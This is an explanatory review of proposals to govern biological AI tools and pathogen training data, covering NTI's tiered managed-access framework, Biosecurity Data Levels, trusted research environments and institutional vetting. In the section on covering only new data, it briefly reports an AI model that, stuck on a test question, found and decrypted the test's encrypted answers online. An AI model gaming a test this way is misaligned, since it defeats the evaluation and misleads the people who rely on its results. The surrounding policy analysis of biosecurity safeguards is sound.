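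Reviewers should also judge a new tool against those already public. Hanke and colleagues call for close review if a planned model might exceed the dangerous capabilities of existing open models. A model that only matches a public one adds less risk, and restricting it would achieve less. Hanke and colleagues would also raise the risk score if the developer holds sensitive data that nobody else has, since outsiders could not easily reproduce the model from open data.

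The review could lead a developer to leave certain data out of training, or to commit in advance to managed access if later tests show a dangerous ability. As a last resort, reviewers could advise against building the model. Hanke and colleagues want the review to be voluntary at first and, if it proves useful, to become compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic. At universities, the process would rely on lead scientists to report that a project needs review, and Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that some scientists may stay silent to protect their funding.

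## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's managed access framework

The Global Risk Index rates biological AI tools but does not cover how developers should release the tools it rates. In January 2026, Carter and Butchello proposed a framework for this on behalf of NTI. It consists of a risk level for each tool, a table of who may use a tool at each level, and a list of checks on users. They followed two principles: restrictions should rise with risk, and security should not shut out people with legitimate uses for a tool. The framework is voluntary, and they expect different groups of developers to adapt the details.

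### Lessons from existing schemes

Carter and Butchello began with six interviews with developers and funders who had set up managed access to a biological tool or database, or were considering it. A small international organisation, for example, had a tool that disguises the sequences of toxins and pathogen proteins to test whether DNA synthesis companies would still catch them. It wanted to share the tool and its test results, but not with everyone, and was considering different checks for different parts of the material. An international collaboration on vaccines expected users from all over the world and had no systematic way to assess the risks of its models.

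Two US national laboratories had stricter arrangements. One works on biodefence and has published some of its tools. It plans to share its AI design systems only with vetted collaborators. Outsiders can use the systems that include experiments, but only on site and under direct supervision. The other never shares its detailed model of how epidemics would unfold in the United States. When a federal agency wants a forecast, the laboratory's staff run the scenario and brief the agency on the results.

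Organizations sometimes manage access for reasons other than security. A small foundation that shares datasets for AI training gives each user an account and an access key, mainly so that the scientists who produced the data can publish first. Many interviewees had judged biosecurity risk case by case, with little guidance.

In a second phase, 15 more people commented on managed access and an early version of the framework. Carter and Butchello then circulated a full draft and discussed it at an online workshop on 24 September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed in total. Their experience is good evidence of what developers would find workable, but it cannot show whether the proposed checks would stop an impostor. Nearly all the contributors named in the paper work for organisations based in the United States or Europe, which is a weakness in a scheme for users worldwide.

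### The four risk levels

The levels run from very low to high, according to how much a tool could help with misuse. Carter and Butchello explain them mainly through examples:

- Level 1 (very low): a model that learns from protein sequences and structures, then predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules.
- Level 2 (low): a biological foundation model, which learns from large and varied collections of protein or genome sequences and works across many domains of life. Nobody has validated this one in the laboratory.
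- Level 3 (medium): a model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, that can evade existing immunity. It is unlikely to work for other viruses.
- Level 4 (high): a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do.

Three factors can raise a tool's level. The first is new experimental data, which may give a model abilities that nobody could reproduce from public sources. Large new sets of pathogen data, or repeated rounds of experiments that feed back into the model, might justify level 4. The second factor is novelty, the ability to design working molecules very different from those in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed this ability. The third is generality, the ability to make predictions or designs for a wide range of organisms.

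Ideally, a developer would rate a tool with biosecurity experts who know where weapons programmes often stall and what different attackers could do. Few developers have such help, so Carter and Butchello adapted a list of misuse scenarios from the Global Risk Index, covering the same eight categories of tool. The developer of a genome design tool, for instance, would ask whether it could help someone get a dangerous sequence past DNA synthesis screening. The guidance has no points or cut-offs, so two careful developers could put the same tool at different levels.

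### Who may use a tool

The level then determines who may have the full model and who may use it through an API:

| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights) | API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All users | All users |
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

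From level 2 upwards, API users need to pass only the check required for full model access one level below. The checks can be lighter because the host can see what users do. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's queries, would reveal unusual behaviour. A host could ask heavy users for more proof of identity. It could also flag requests for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, then question the user or withhold the result. A few participants suggested a link to law enforcement. But Carter and Butchello consider many of these methods underdeveloped, so the lighter checks rely partly on oversight that hosts cannot yet provide.

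A few interviewees also hoped that an API with basic identity checks would keep out bots, including large language models that operate tools on their own. That protection would begin only at level 3, since anyone can use a level 2 tool through its API without an identity check.

### What the checks involve

The checks are cumulative, so each class of user has to pass those for the classes listed before it:

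- Identifiable, legitimate users go through an automated check of their email address or phone number. They also need a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can show this. If the institution is unfamiliar, the person doing the check looks for a website or other public information.
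- Users with a reason to access the tool prove their identity more firmly, through a phone or video call or a government document. They also show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications, conferences, an ORCID (a registered number that identifies a researcher) or an employer that does relevant work. If a training course on preventing misuse is available, they complete it.
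- Users with a specific project supply evidence of their plans, such as a grant document or proof that their institution supports or oversees the work. The developer or platform can also contact a colleague who knows about the project.

The checks for users "with a reason" establish who someone is and whether that person is a scientist, but they hardly examine the reason. A virologist with bad intentions could pass them without lying. Only the project check closely examines what a person plans to do, and it applies only to people who want the full version of a level 4 model. People using the same model through its API would not have to document a project, so the host would have to judge their purpose from their queries.

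Carter and Butchello borrowed the checks from DNA synthesis companies. Level 2 resembles the checks considered good practice for orders of harmless DNA, and even the project check is lighter than what companies often require for pathogen DNA. The main difference is that DNA companies ship physical material, while AI tools supply only information. Carter and Butchello note that tools connected to laboratory robots may need closer oversight.

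### Conditions on sharing

The licence terms also become stricter with each level. For level 1, Carter and Butchello suggest an ordinary open-source licence. The MIT licence, for example, lets people use, change and share software as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. A level 2 licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users, so in practice each recipient has to check the next one. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid any further sharing.

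Developers of these riskier tools could require a signature instead of a click on "I agree". They could also keep the weights on a protected system, where approved users could work with them but not download them. For level 4 this seems much safer than a signature, which cannot undo a leak. If a tool has built-in safeguards, the licence could require users to keep them in place. No standard licences for biological AI tools exist yet, and several interviewees said that templates would save them time and legal fees.

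### The gene-therapy model by both routes

Adeno-associated virus is useful in medicine because it can carry a working gene into a patient's cells without causing disease. But many people have already been infected with it, and their antibodies can block the treatment. A model that designs variants these antibodies don't recognise could make gene therapy available to more patients. However, helping a virus evade immunity is also a task that worries biosecurity experts. Carter and Butchello put the model at level 3 rather than level 4, presumably because it is limited to one harmless virus.

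Suppose a researcher at a university hospital wants to try the model. If the developer offers an API, she registers with her hospital email address. Once the host confirms the address and her affiliation, she can submit a starting sequence and receive candidate variants. The host keeps a record of her queries.

Later she wants to train the model further on her laboratory's unpublished measurements without sending them to anyone else's server, so she needs the full model. The developer holds a video call with her or checks her passport, looks up her publications, and asks her to complete a training course if one exists. She signs a licence that forbids her to share the model, so a collaborator at another university has to apply for a separate copy. The developer doesn't ask for her grant documents, because the project check begins at level 4.

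After a user downloads a model, the developer can no longer see what the user does with it. The weights would probably be of little use for a more dangerous virus, but the code might help someone who has data on one. Carter and Butchello suggest that a developer can publish even the code and training data if few people could afford to repeat the training. That protection may be weakening. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding agents could rebuild selected functions of some biological tools from published descriptions and training data, for tens of dollars per attempt.

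### Do broad foundation models belong at level 2?

The level 2 example, a foundation model, is harder to defend. Generality is one factor that can raise a tool's level, and foundation models are the most general biological tools. Yet Carter and Butchello rate this one below the gene-therapy model, which works for a single virus.

The framework does not explain the ranking, but its other two factors suggest a reason. The foundation model in the example was trained on large, general sequence collections, not data from new pathogen experiments, and nobody has shown in the laboratory that its designs work. Performance data also support a low rating. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of recent developments, biological foundation models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, and purpose-built tools do better on specific tasks. In a benchmark study from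 November 2025, general DNA models were less effective than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and identifying the mutations that change it.

NTI adds that fine-tuning may close this gap, and level 2 lets any identifiable, legitimate user download the weights and fine-tune the model. A rating of Evo 2 as released, for example, would have missed the ability it gained when other researchers trained it on human viruses.

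Laboratory validation is also an unreliable way to divide models into levels, because scientists can test a model's designs long after its release. They have already confirmed some designs from ESM3 and the Evo models. Such results may justify a higher level under Carter and Butchello's criteria, but if hundreds of people already have the weights, raising the level won't remove their access.

Level 2 therefore makes sense for a foundation model behind an API, where the host can add checks when new evidence appears. For the weights, level 3 would fit the framework's reasoning better, since it requires stronger proof of identity and forbids sharing. Even then, the scientists who retrained Evo 2 could probably have passed the checks, so only the licence terms or a hosted copy could have limited what they did.

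### Who would run it, and at what cost

Developers would rate their own tools, preferably before training, so that they can build an API into the project if they need one. Carter and Butchello report that many interviewees thought registration at level 2 would add little burden for users. At levels 3 and 4, someone would have to make video calls and read project plans, and most developers would need more money and staff for that.

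Shared platforms could take over much of this work. Carter and Butchello use "platform" to mean both the computers that hold the tools and the organisation that decides who may use them. A platform could serve an existing community, such as the scientists supported by one funder. Its organisers would know many of the users and their projects, which is most helpful for tools at the higher levels. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform of this kind. An independent platform would be better suited to the lower levels, where there are many similar tools and many kinds of user. It could attract scientists by letting them compare tools, and developers by showing them how often people use their tools.

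Some commercial sites already work similarly. Neurosnap, Rowan and Tamarind Bio offer biological tools through simple web interfaces. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of all kinds, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence. NTI describes the growing number of web and API services as new examples of managed access. However, these companies did not set up their services to prevent misuse and may not check users as closely as the framework recommends.

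Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected a platform to be expensive to set up and maintain, with costs for computing, software development and user support. The case studies also include legal fees and the staff time needed to check each user. Carter and Butchello do not estimate the total. These costs were a problem for the smaller organisations, whereas the national laboratories already had computers, lawyers and vetting procedures. A national laboratory might therefore find it easier to host a platform, but scientists abroad may find it difficult to take part in one run by the US government.

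Most of the money would have to come from research funders. Carter and Butchello want them to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for new platforms, licence templates and better ways to monitor APIs. NTI's slides for the US National Academies, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, list the National Science Foundation and NIH as government funders that should support such platforms.

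A platform also has to protect its own systems. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted cybersecurity partners, and within days there were reports of unauthorised access, according to NTI. A university group with a part-time administrator would probably not do better at preventing it.

### Objections and replies

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions. A scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications and no institutional email address, and several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted criteria flexible enough for such cases. The framework accepts a reasonable explanation in place of some credentials. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge what applicants submit. Another stressed free or low-cost access for all legitimate users.

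Flexible review relies on people, who are slower and more expensive than automated checks. A malicious applicant can also give them a reasonable explanation. Carter and Butchello want platforms to apply their criteria consistently, which becomes harder with every exception. They acknowledge that decisions will ultimately depend on the good faith of the people who make them.

Some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves. One interviewee said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. The framework includes no specific measure to address this. Users can access level 1 tools and the APIs of level 2 tools without giving their names, but must identify themselves for anything riskier. Carter and Butchello propose no rules on how long a platform may keep users' details or who may see them. Such rules would matter even more if hosts reported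 suspicious queries to the police.

Most journals and many funders expect authors to make their data and tools openly available. The national laboratory with the epidemic model found very few journals that would publish its results without the model, and several other interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. Carter and Butchello propose that platforms provide the full code, data and weights when peer review requires them. One participant suggested that journals could run or support the platforms themselves, and NTI has urged publishers to adopt policies that include options between fully open and fully closed release. Access through a platform would satisfy reviewers, but a reader who wanted to repeat the work five years later would have to apply for access, and the platform might no longer exist.

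*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a February 2026 blog post by a University of Virginia academic, praises the NTI paper but argues that it overlooks academic incentives. The author, who serves on promotion and tenure committees, writes that it took years to persuade them to value open-source software as well as journal articles, and that most still would not see a managed access release as a meaningful contribution. Hosting a tool also costs money for years. The author therefore worries that it will be hard to get academic laboratories, where most of the latest models are being developed, to adopt the recommendations.

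The usage figures that a platform collects could partly meet this objection, because an academic could show them to a committee. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, May 2026) focuses on funding instead. It recommends that funders make biosecurity measures a condition of grants and treat the staff and computing involved as essential costs. It also suggests prizes, and calls for funders and publishers to set norms for tiered access to new biological datasets.

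Grant conditions would affect scientists who might ignore a voluntary framework, and the extra money could pay for hosting. But universities themselves would have to change how their committees compare a candidate whose open tool has thousands of users with one whose restricted tool has 40.

### Progress since January 2026

When NTI published the framework, it promised to develop clearer risk tiers with other organisations and to "explore the possibility" of building a demonstration platform. A month later, Yassif wrote more firmly that NTI would define risk tiers and work with partners to develop the platform.

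By June 2026, the *AIxBio Global Forum*, an international group of experts that NTI convenes, had listed neither among the year's activities. In September, NTI reviewed its work on technology governance and still called the framework "proposed". It reported more progress on related safeguards. With the company Lattice Automation, it had built a prototype of the signed design records suggested in its 2024 paper. It had also developed a method for screening what users enter into protein design tools, which API hosts could use to spot worrying requests.

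That summer, NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI also started a working group to standardise tests of what AI systems can do in biology. Better tests could help developers place their tools at the right level. But several experts told NTI that test results cannot guide policy until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. The framework does not set that limit, so a developer who applies it today still has to judge the tool by comparing it with four short examples.

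## Biosecurity Data Levels for AI training data

Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) would control access to the data used to build biological AI tools, whereas NTI's framework controls access to the finished tools. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort pathogen data into five levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, with stricter controls at each higher level. They would leave the vast majority of biological data open, and they present their categories as hypotheses that still need testing. A shorter companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, appeared in *Science* on 5 February 2026.

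### The Asilomar statement

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their statement became the model for NIH's safety guidelines and influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. A 50th anniversary summit in February 2025 produced 27 statements, called "entreaties", which participants drafted and revised over the following three months. Each needed endorsement from at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

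More than 100 researchers endorsed the statement on AI. Its abstract, which Bromberg published in *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, lists tiered access, audits of AI systems and compulsory screening of DNA orders among the promising safeguards, but warns that many of these still need to be developed or properly evaluated. The full statement suggested "data access levels" inspired by biosafety levels. Rice University describes these levels, despite their name, as a way to rank AI models by risk that would need support from other measures, such as watermarks and checks on users.

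The 100 researchers endorsed the 2025 statement, which supports data controls in general. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which proposes the five-level framework, came a year later and has nine authors. Some news reports overstated the framework's support. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* wrongly says the 100 researchers endorsed the framework itself, and Iraola Iribarren, in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, calls the framework an open letter.

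### The five levels and their controls

Each level is defined by what an AI model could learn from the data:

| Level | Data covered | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None (monitoring is optional) |
| BDL-1 | Data that reveal general patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access |
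| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Identity accreditation |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Use approval |
| BDL-4 | Data on what makes variants from families with human pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

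BDL-1 consists mainly of sequences and protein structures. Most of the data at BDL-2 and above are functional, meaning they connect a sequence to what the virus does. The traits at the higher levels and the Johns Hopkins list of capabilities of concern come from the same debates about laboratory research.

The Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) are deliberately named after the biosafety levels, but the two scales do not match. A laboratory might do an experiment at biosafety level 2 and produce data at a higher or lower BDL. The restricted levels cover only viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins stay at BDL-0.

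Bloomfield and colleagues name the access controls but explain them only briefly. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote both papers, gives some more detail in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. At BDL-1, users would need an account, and the host would check that they are legitimate researchers. For data that tie a pathogen to its most dangerous traits, researchers would also have to say what model they intend to build and why, then wait for approval. Pannu thinks even minor barriers would help, because anyone can now download such data anonymously. She is mainly worried about lone actors and small groups, because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which could not aim it and would have to vaccinate its own population secretly.

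Technical security gets stricter at each level, along with the access rules. At BDL-1, the host logs who uses the data, limits how much each user can retrieve and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves their job. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and watermarks, which are hidden marks that help officials trace a leaked copy to its source. At BDL-3, the host also plants decoys, which might be records of proteins that could never fold, to help it spot anyone who opens them. BDL-4 adds facial recognition and a misuse detector that several institutions train together without pooling their data.

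Many of these methods are immature, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. Watermarks may not survive editing, and a thief could plant one to incriminate someone else. Recognising users by how they type takes months of observation. Keeping the data hidden from the researcher throughout an analysis is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. For now, the top two levels would therefore depend mostly on trusted research environments, which are older and better tested.

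### How a trusted research environment works

A trusted research environment is a secure computing facility where approved researchers analyse sensitive data that they cannot take away. Normally, a scientist downloads a dataset and runs a program on it. In a trusted research environment, the scientist sends the program to the data. Bloomfield and colleagues base their version on the Five Safes, the same headings that four US organisations recommended for government supercomputers in 2024. A project would go through these steps:

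1. The researcher and their institution sign an agreement that limits use of the data to an approved project. The host verifies the researcher's identity and may require security training.
2. The host provides only the data the project needs and, where possible, replaces raw sequences with numerical summaries.
3. The program runs on isolated computers that accept no incoming internet connections. The host controls which software the researcher can install.
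4. A reviewer checks the results before they leave. With health records, the reviewer looks for anything that could identify a patient. With pathogen data, they would also look for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions.

A model trained on restricted data needs extra rules because its weights contain what it has learned from that data. For the most hazardous data, the weights would have to stay in the environment where the model was trained. For other data, a developer might be able to take the model out after it passes safety tests and the developer agrees to safeguards. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that publishing a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data would defeat the purpose of restricting the data. NTI's framework could then apply to the model, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes the two schemes as complementary.

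Health researchers already do useful work with data they don't hold. OpenSAFELY, set up in England in 2020, lets them analyse patients' records without seeing them, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative does something similar in the United States. But most health studies need far less computing power than training a large AI model. Bloomfield and colleagues expect pathogen data to require special computing clusters or agreements with big cloud companies, and they want Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use for a fee.

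Pannu would rather not have the government run these facilities, because many researchers have been unhappy with the ones it has set up. She suggests that universities or large research collaborations build them to government standards. She also thinks the arrangement could help scientists, since AI research is easier when all the data are in one place. A May 2026 memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium supports this point. Judd (2026) complains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that US biological data are scattered among separate collections that do not work together, and proposes managed access as part of the solution.

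### What happened when developers left out viral data

The scheme assumes that a model's abilities depend on its training data. This may seem obvious, but a model that had learned the general rules of biology might be able to fill the gap by itself. The best test so far comes from ESM3. Its developers trained two small versions of the model with the same amount of computation. For one of them, they first removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled proteins from viruses or from other organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They then compared the two:

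| Test | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structures of viral proteins (accuracy, from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of mutations matches the order measured in the laboratory. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. The tests used 28 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 189 on other proteins. After filtering, the model did no better on viral proteins than a table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature. The table contains no information about any particular protein family.

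The result is limited because the unfiltered version was not very good at viral proteins either, so filtering removed only a modest ability. Filtering also had little effect on structure prediction, perhaps because viral proteins fold according to the same physical rules as other proteins. Leaving out data can therefore harm some abilities much more than others.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses. When users asked it to generate the genomes of human viruses, it returned only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Pannu, who worked on the exclusion, calls the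 performance effectively random. The team did not train a second Evo 2 with these viruses included, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the failure was due to leaving them out.

Leaving data out of a model's training offers little protection while anyone can download the data, because further training can restore part of the lost ability. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the data themselves need protection. They point out that code and computing power are widely available, whereas pathogen data are expensive to produce and require a laboratory and expertise.

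Controlling data also has an advantage for academics, because developers could publish more models openly if the most sensitive data were secure. Outsiders would lack the data to retrain those models for harm. Pannu and her co-authors considered restricting models, but she doubted that security rules could overcome biologists' habit of sharing them. Moritz Hanke, another co-author, told Iraola Iribarren that data limits may be among the most promising options now that developers worldwide release open-weight models.

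### Are functional data the right target?

The higher levels are based on a second assumption, that functional data contribute most to dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a genome alone reveals little about how easily a virus will spread or how ill it will make people, because cells and organisms are so complex. To predict these traits, a model would need to be trained on many sequences paired with their measured effects.

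The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 show that viral data matter, but they do not test whether functional measurements matter more than sequences. In both cases the developers mainly removed sequences, and in ESM3's case some structures, which belong at BDL-1. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without each type of data, then comparing what they can do. The authors call for this kind of study.

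However, some evidence suggests that sequences alone can be enough for some tasks. On viral proteins, both versions of ESM3 did worse than EVMutation, an older statistical method that learns only from the sequences of related proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves note that several models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will grow, and cite the bacteria-infecting viruses that scientists designed with the Evo models. Sequences were enough to design those viruses, but nobody has shown that they would be enough to make a human virus spread faster.

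The authors accept that they would have to revise the scheme if models learn to generalise from sequences. This could be difficult because raising sequences to a higher level would do little about the enormous number of viral genomes already online, and new genomes are essential for tracking outbreaks. Functional data are much better suited to access controls because fewer laboratories produce them.

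The boundary around viruses that infect eukaryotes raises a similar problem. Data on viruses that infect only bacteria stay at BDL-0 because these viruses are harmless to people and may help treat infections. But Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that a model able to design them might be fairly easy to adapt to human pathogens. Yassif, who signed the Asilomar statement, considers it an open question whether controls can focus on human pathogens or must cover a wider range of biological data.

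### Why the scheme covers only new data

The proposed rules apply only to data that scientists have not yet produced, since withdrawing public data would probably fail and could do harm. AI agents also make it harder to conceal data that is publicly accessible. The host of The Cognitive Revolution describes how Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a test question, found the encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them.

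A rule for new data could still be worthwhile because the supply is about to change. Pannu calls most existing biological data messy because scientists collected them by hand for many different purposes. She expects robots to make thousands of deliberate changes to a biological system and record each result. AI learns much more easily from such systematic data, and the US government wants large scientific datasets for its Genesis Mission, a programme to build AI for research. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report, good datasets are still scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The summary also calls biological data the leading indicator of new AI capabilities, so knowing about a large pathogen dataset in advance would warn officials of what models might soon be able to do.

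Under the cut-off, researchers could need an account to download a newly sequenced viral genome but not to download nearly identical older ones. At BDL-1, where the public collections are already huge, the burden of the restrictions may therefore outweigh their benefit. The restrictions make more sense for BDL-3 and BDL-4 measurements that have no public equivalent.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Under the proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn the broad levels into precise rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. It would revise the rules regularly as AI and laboratory methods improve.

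The lead scientist would classify a study before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiments. Scientists who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body, as people already can with some Environmental Protection Agency decisions.

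Bloomfield and colleagues derive this design from the failings of earlier research oversight:

- **Vague rules.** US policy on dual-use research asks scientists whether they "reasonably anticipate" a dangerous result, and ethics committees often have to judge studies far outside their expertise. Precise rules would treat similar cases alike and save time.
- **Oversight by interested parties.** NIH has often written the safety rules for research that it also pays for, then left universities to enforce them. This protects academic freedom, but neither party is neutral.
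- **Delay without appeal.** NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have called some decisions arbitrary, and have little chance of overturning them.
- **Gaps in coverage.** NIH's rules on recombinant DNA bind only institutions that accept its grants. The Pathogen Data Board's rules would also apply to privately funded work.

The current levels don't meet the first standard. Each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, which is almost the same wording the paper criticises. The paper acknowledges that the definitions need much more work to be objective, and leaves most of that work to the board.

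Local committees would also keep an important role, even though universities have an interest in seeing their own research go ahead. Clear rules, board review of the riskiest studies and independent appeals would limit the damage from a lenient committee. Critics of scientific self-regulation may want more than these safeguards. During the 2025 summit, civil society groups published an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Although a board of experts only would be more independent than a funder, it would not represent the public.

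Congress may take years to act, so the authors suggest that NIH and similar funders abroad write the first rules. NIH has done this before, when it pioneered rules for research on human subjects at its own hospital and when it later worked with leading geneticists on the first guidelines for genetic engineering. Grant conditions do not bind a company that pays for its own experiments, so the authors consider rules from NIH alone undesirable in the long run.

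A US law would not bind laboratories abroad, and a dataset published in one country is available everywhere. The proposal therefore depends on other countries with major biology laboratories adopting similar rules. The United States could achieve a lot by going first, since it produces most of the data at the higher levels, according to the summary of a *Scaling Laws* interview with two of the proposal's authors (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). Pannu also thinks that China has as much reason as the United States to prevent a pandemic, and so to support data controls.

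### Classifying a vaccine study

Suppose a university laboratory wants to improve a vaccine against a common respiratory virus. It plans to find out how well antibodies from vaccinated volunteers recognise the variants now in circulation. Before the work starts, the lead scientist lists the data that the study will use or produce:

- The volunteers' reports of side effects are BDL-0. Privacy law still protects them, but they would not help anyone design a virus.
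- New genome sequences of the circulating variants are BDL-1.
- Measurements that show how well each variant evades antibodies are at least BDL-3, because the virus infects humans and the data link its sequence to immune evasion.
- Published sequences that the laboratory downloads for comparison are outside the scheme, because they are not new.

Whether the antibody measurements belong at BDL-4 depends on the virus family. They stay at BDL-3 if the family has no pandemic potential. If it does, the answer is unclear. The definition of BDL-4 refers to variants with *enhanced* abilities compared with known natural strains, and this laboratory studies only natural ones. But the examples listed under BDL-4 include any functional tests of immune evasion in such families. Two careful committees could disagree, so the board would have to settle the matter in its rules.

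If the committee confirms BDL-3 by its deadline, the laboratory puts the antibody measurements in a trusted research environment and can still publish its overall findings, such as how much protection the vaccine gives against each variant. A company that wants to train a vaccine design model on the measurements applies for approval, explains its purpose and trains the model inside the environment. Someone who only wants to collect data on immune evasion can no longer download the file anonymously.

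### The outbreak exemption

Scientists need to share data quickly during an outbreak, so Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The *Science* article suggests that expert panels could decide when to lift them.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by the University of Virginia academic who worried about tenure committees, tests the idea on early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, work that could fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech were already using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to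 lift the restrictions in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the panel might not yet have met. The author admires the scheme overall but wants a quick exemption that does not depend on committee deliberation.

An automatic trigger would be faster than a panel, but it would have to be sensitive. One tied to a pandemic declaration would have acted two months too late. A more sensitive trigger would sometimes release data for an outbreak that soon fades, and nobody could recall the data.

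The exemption also cannot help with work done before an outbreak. As Pannu explained to The Cognitive Revolution, vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the related virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Under the proposed scheme, approved virologists could still have used the functional data from that research. But in January 2020, many scientists who had never worked on coronaviruses wanted the data too. For them, the speed of approval would have mattered as much as the exemption, so trusted research environments would need a way to approve new users quickly in an emergency.

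### How much research would be affected

Supporters often say the scheme would restrict about 1% of biological data. The number comes from the podcast interview, in which the host asked whether BDL-0 would contain 99% of all data. Pannu called that "a pretty good guess" and added that no actual figures exist because nobody tracks these datasets. She thinks BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer, and that the specialised virology laboratories that produce the most sensitive data probably already limit access to it.

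Restricting even a small share of the data could affect many people. BDL-1 covers new sequences from any virus that infects animals, plants or fungi. A plant scientist who tracks a crop disease might need an account and have their downloads monitored, although their work has little to do with human pandemics. The burden on these users will depend on how easy registration is and whether the board narrows the definition.

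Lu and Lewis (2025) raised a more general objection that also applies to this scheme in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, four months before the two papers appeared. They regard policies that focus on dual-use risks as reactive, and want governments to promote the benefits of biological AI as well, for example by investing in public priorities. Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this. They want public money for shared computing facilities, and they expect common data standards to give legitimate researchers better training data. If Congress passed the restrictions without the funding, however, small laboratories would have to comply without the secure computers they need to use the data.

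Nobody will know the full cost until someone finds out who produces the restricted data. Pannu says that government-funded work is fairly visible, but that much less is known about private laboratories, which the proposed law would cover but an NIH policy would not.

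## Know Your Scientist: research institutions as gatekeepers

NTI's framework and the Biosecurity Data Levels both need someone to decide whether an applicant is a legitimate scientist. Under NTI's framework, the developer or hosting platform checks each user itself. In February 2026, Feldman and colleagues, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Yale Law School, proposed giving much of this work to the applicant's own university, hospital or company. Their framework has three "tiers", but these are layers of checking that apply together, not levels of access:

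| Tier | Who runs it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| I: institutional gatekeeping | The research institution | Confirms the researcher's identity, role and purpose, and vouches for them to the host |
| II: output screening | The host | Compares designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions |
| III: behavioural monitoring | The host, with the institution's help | Looks for activity over time that does not fit the declared purpose |

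### Why screening designs is not enough

The proposal starts from the claim that no software can reliably judge whether a newly designed protein is harmful. The usual method compares a protein's sequence with a database of known sequences. It catches close relatives of known pathogens but can miss a protein that has the same function but a very different sequence. Another method predicts what the protein does, such as whether it attaches to a receptor on human cells, which most viruses must do before they can enter.

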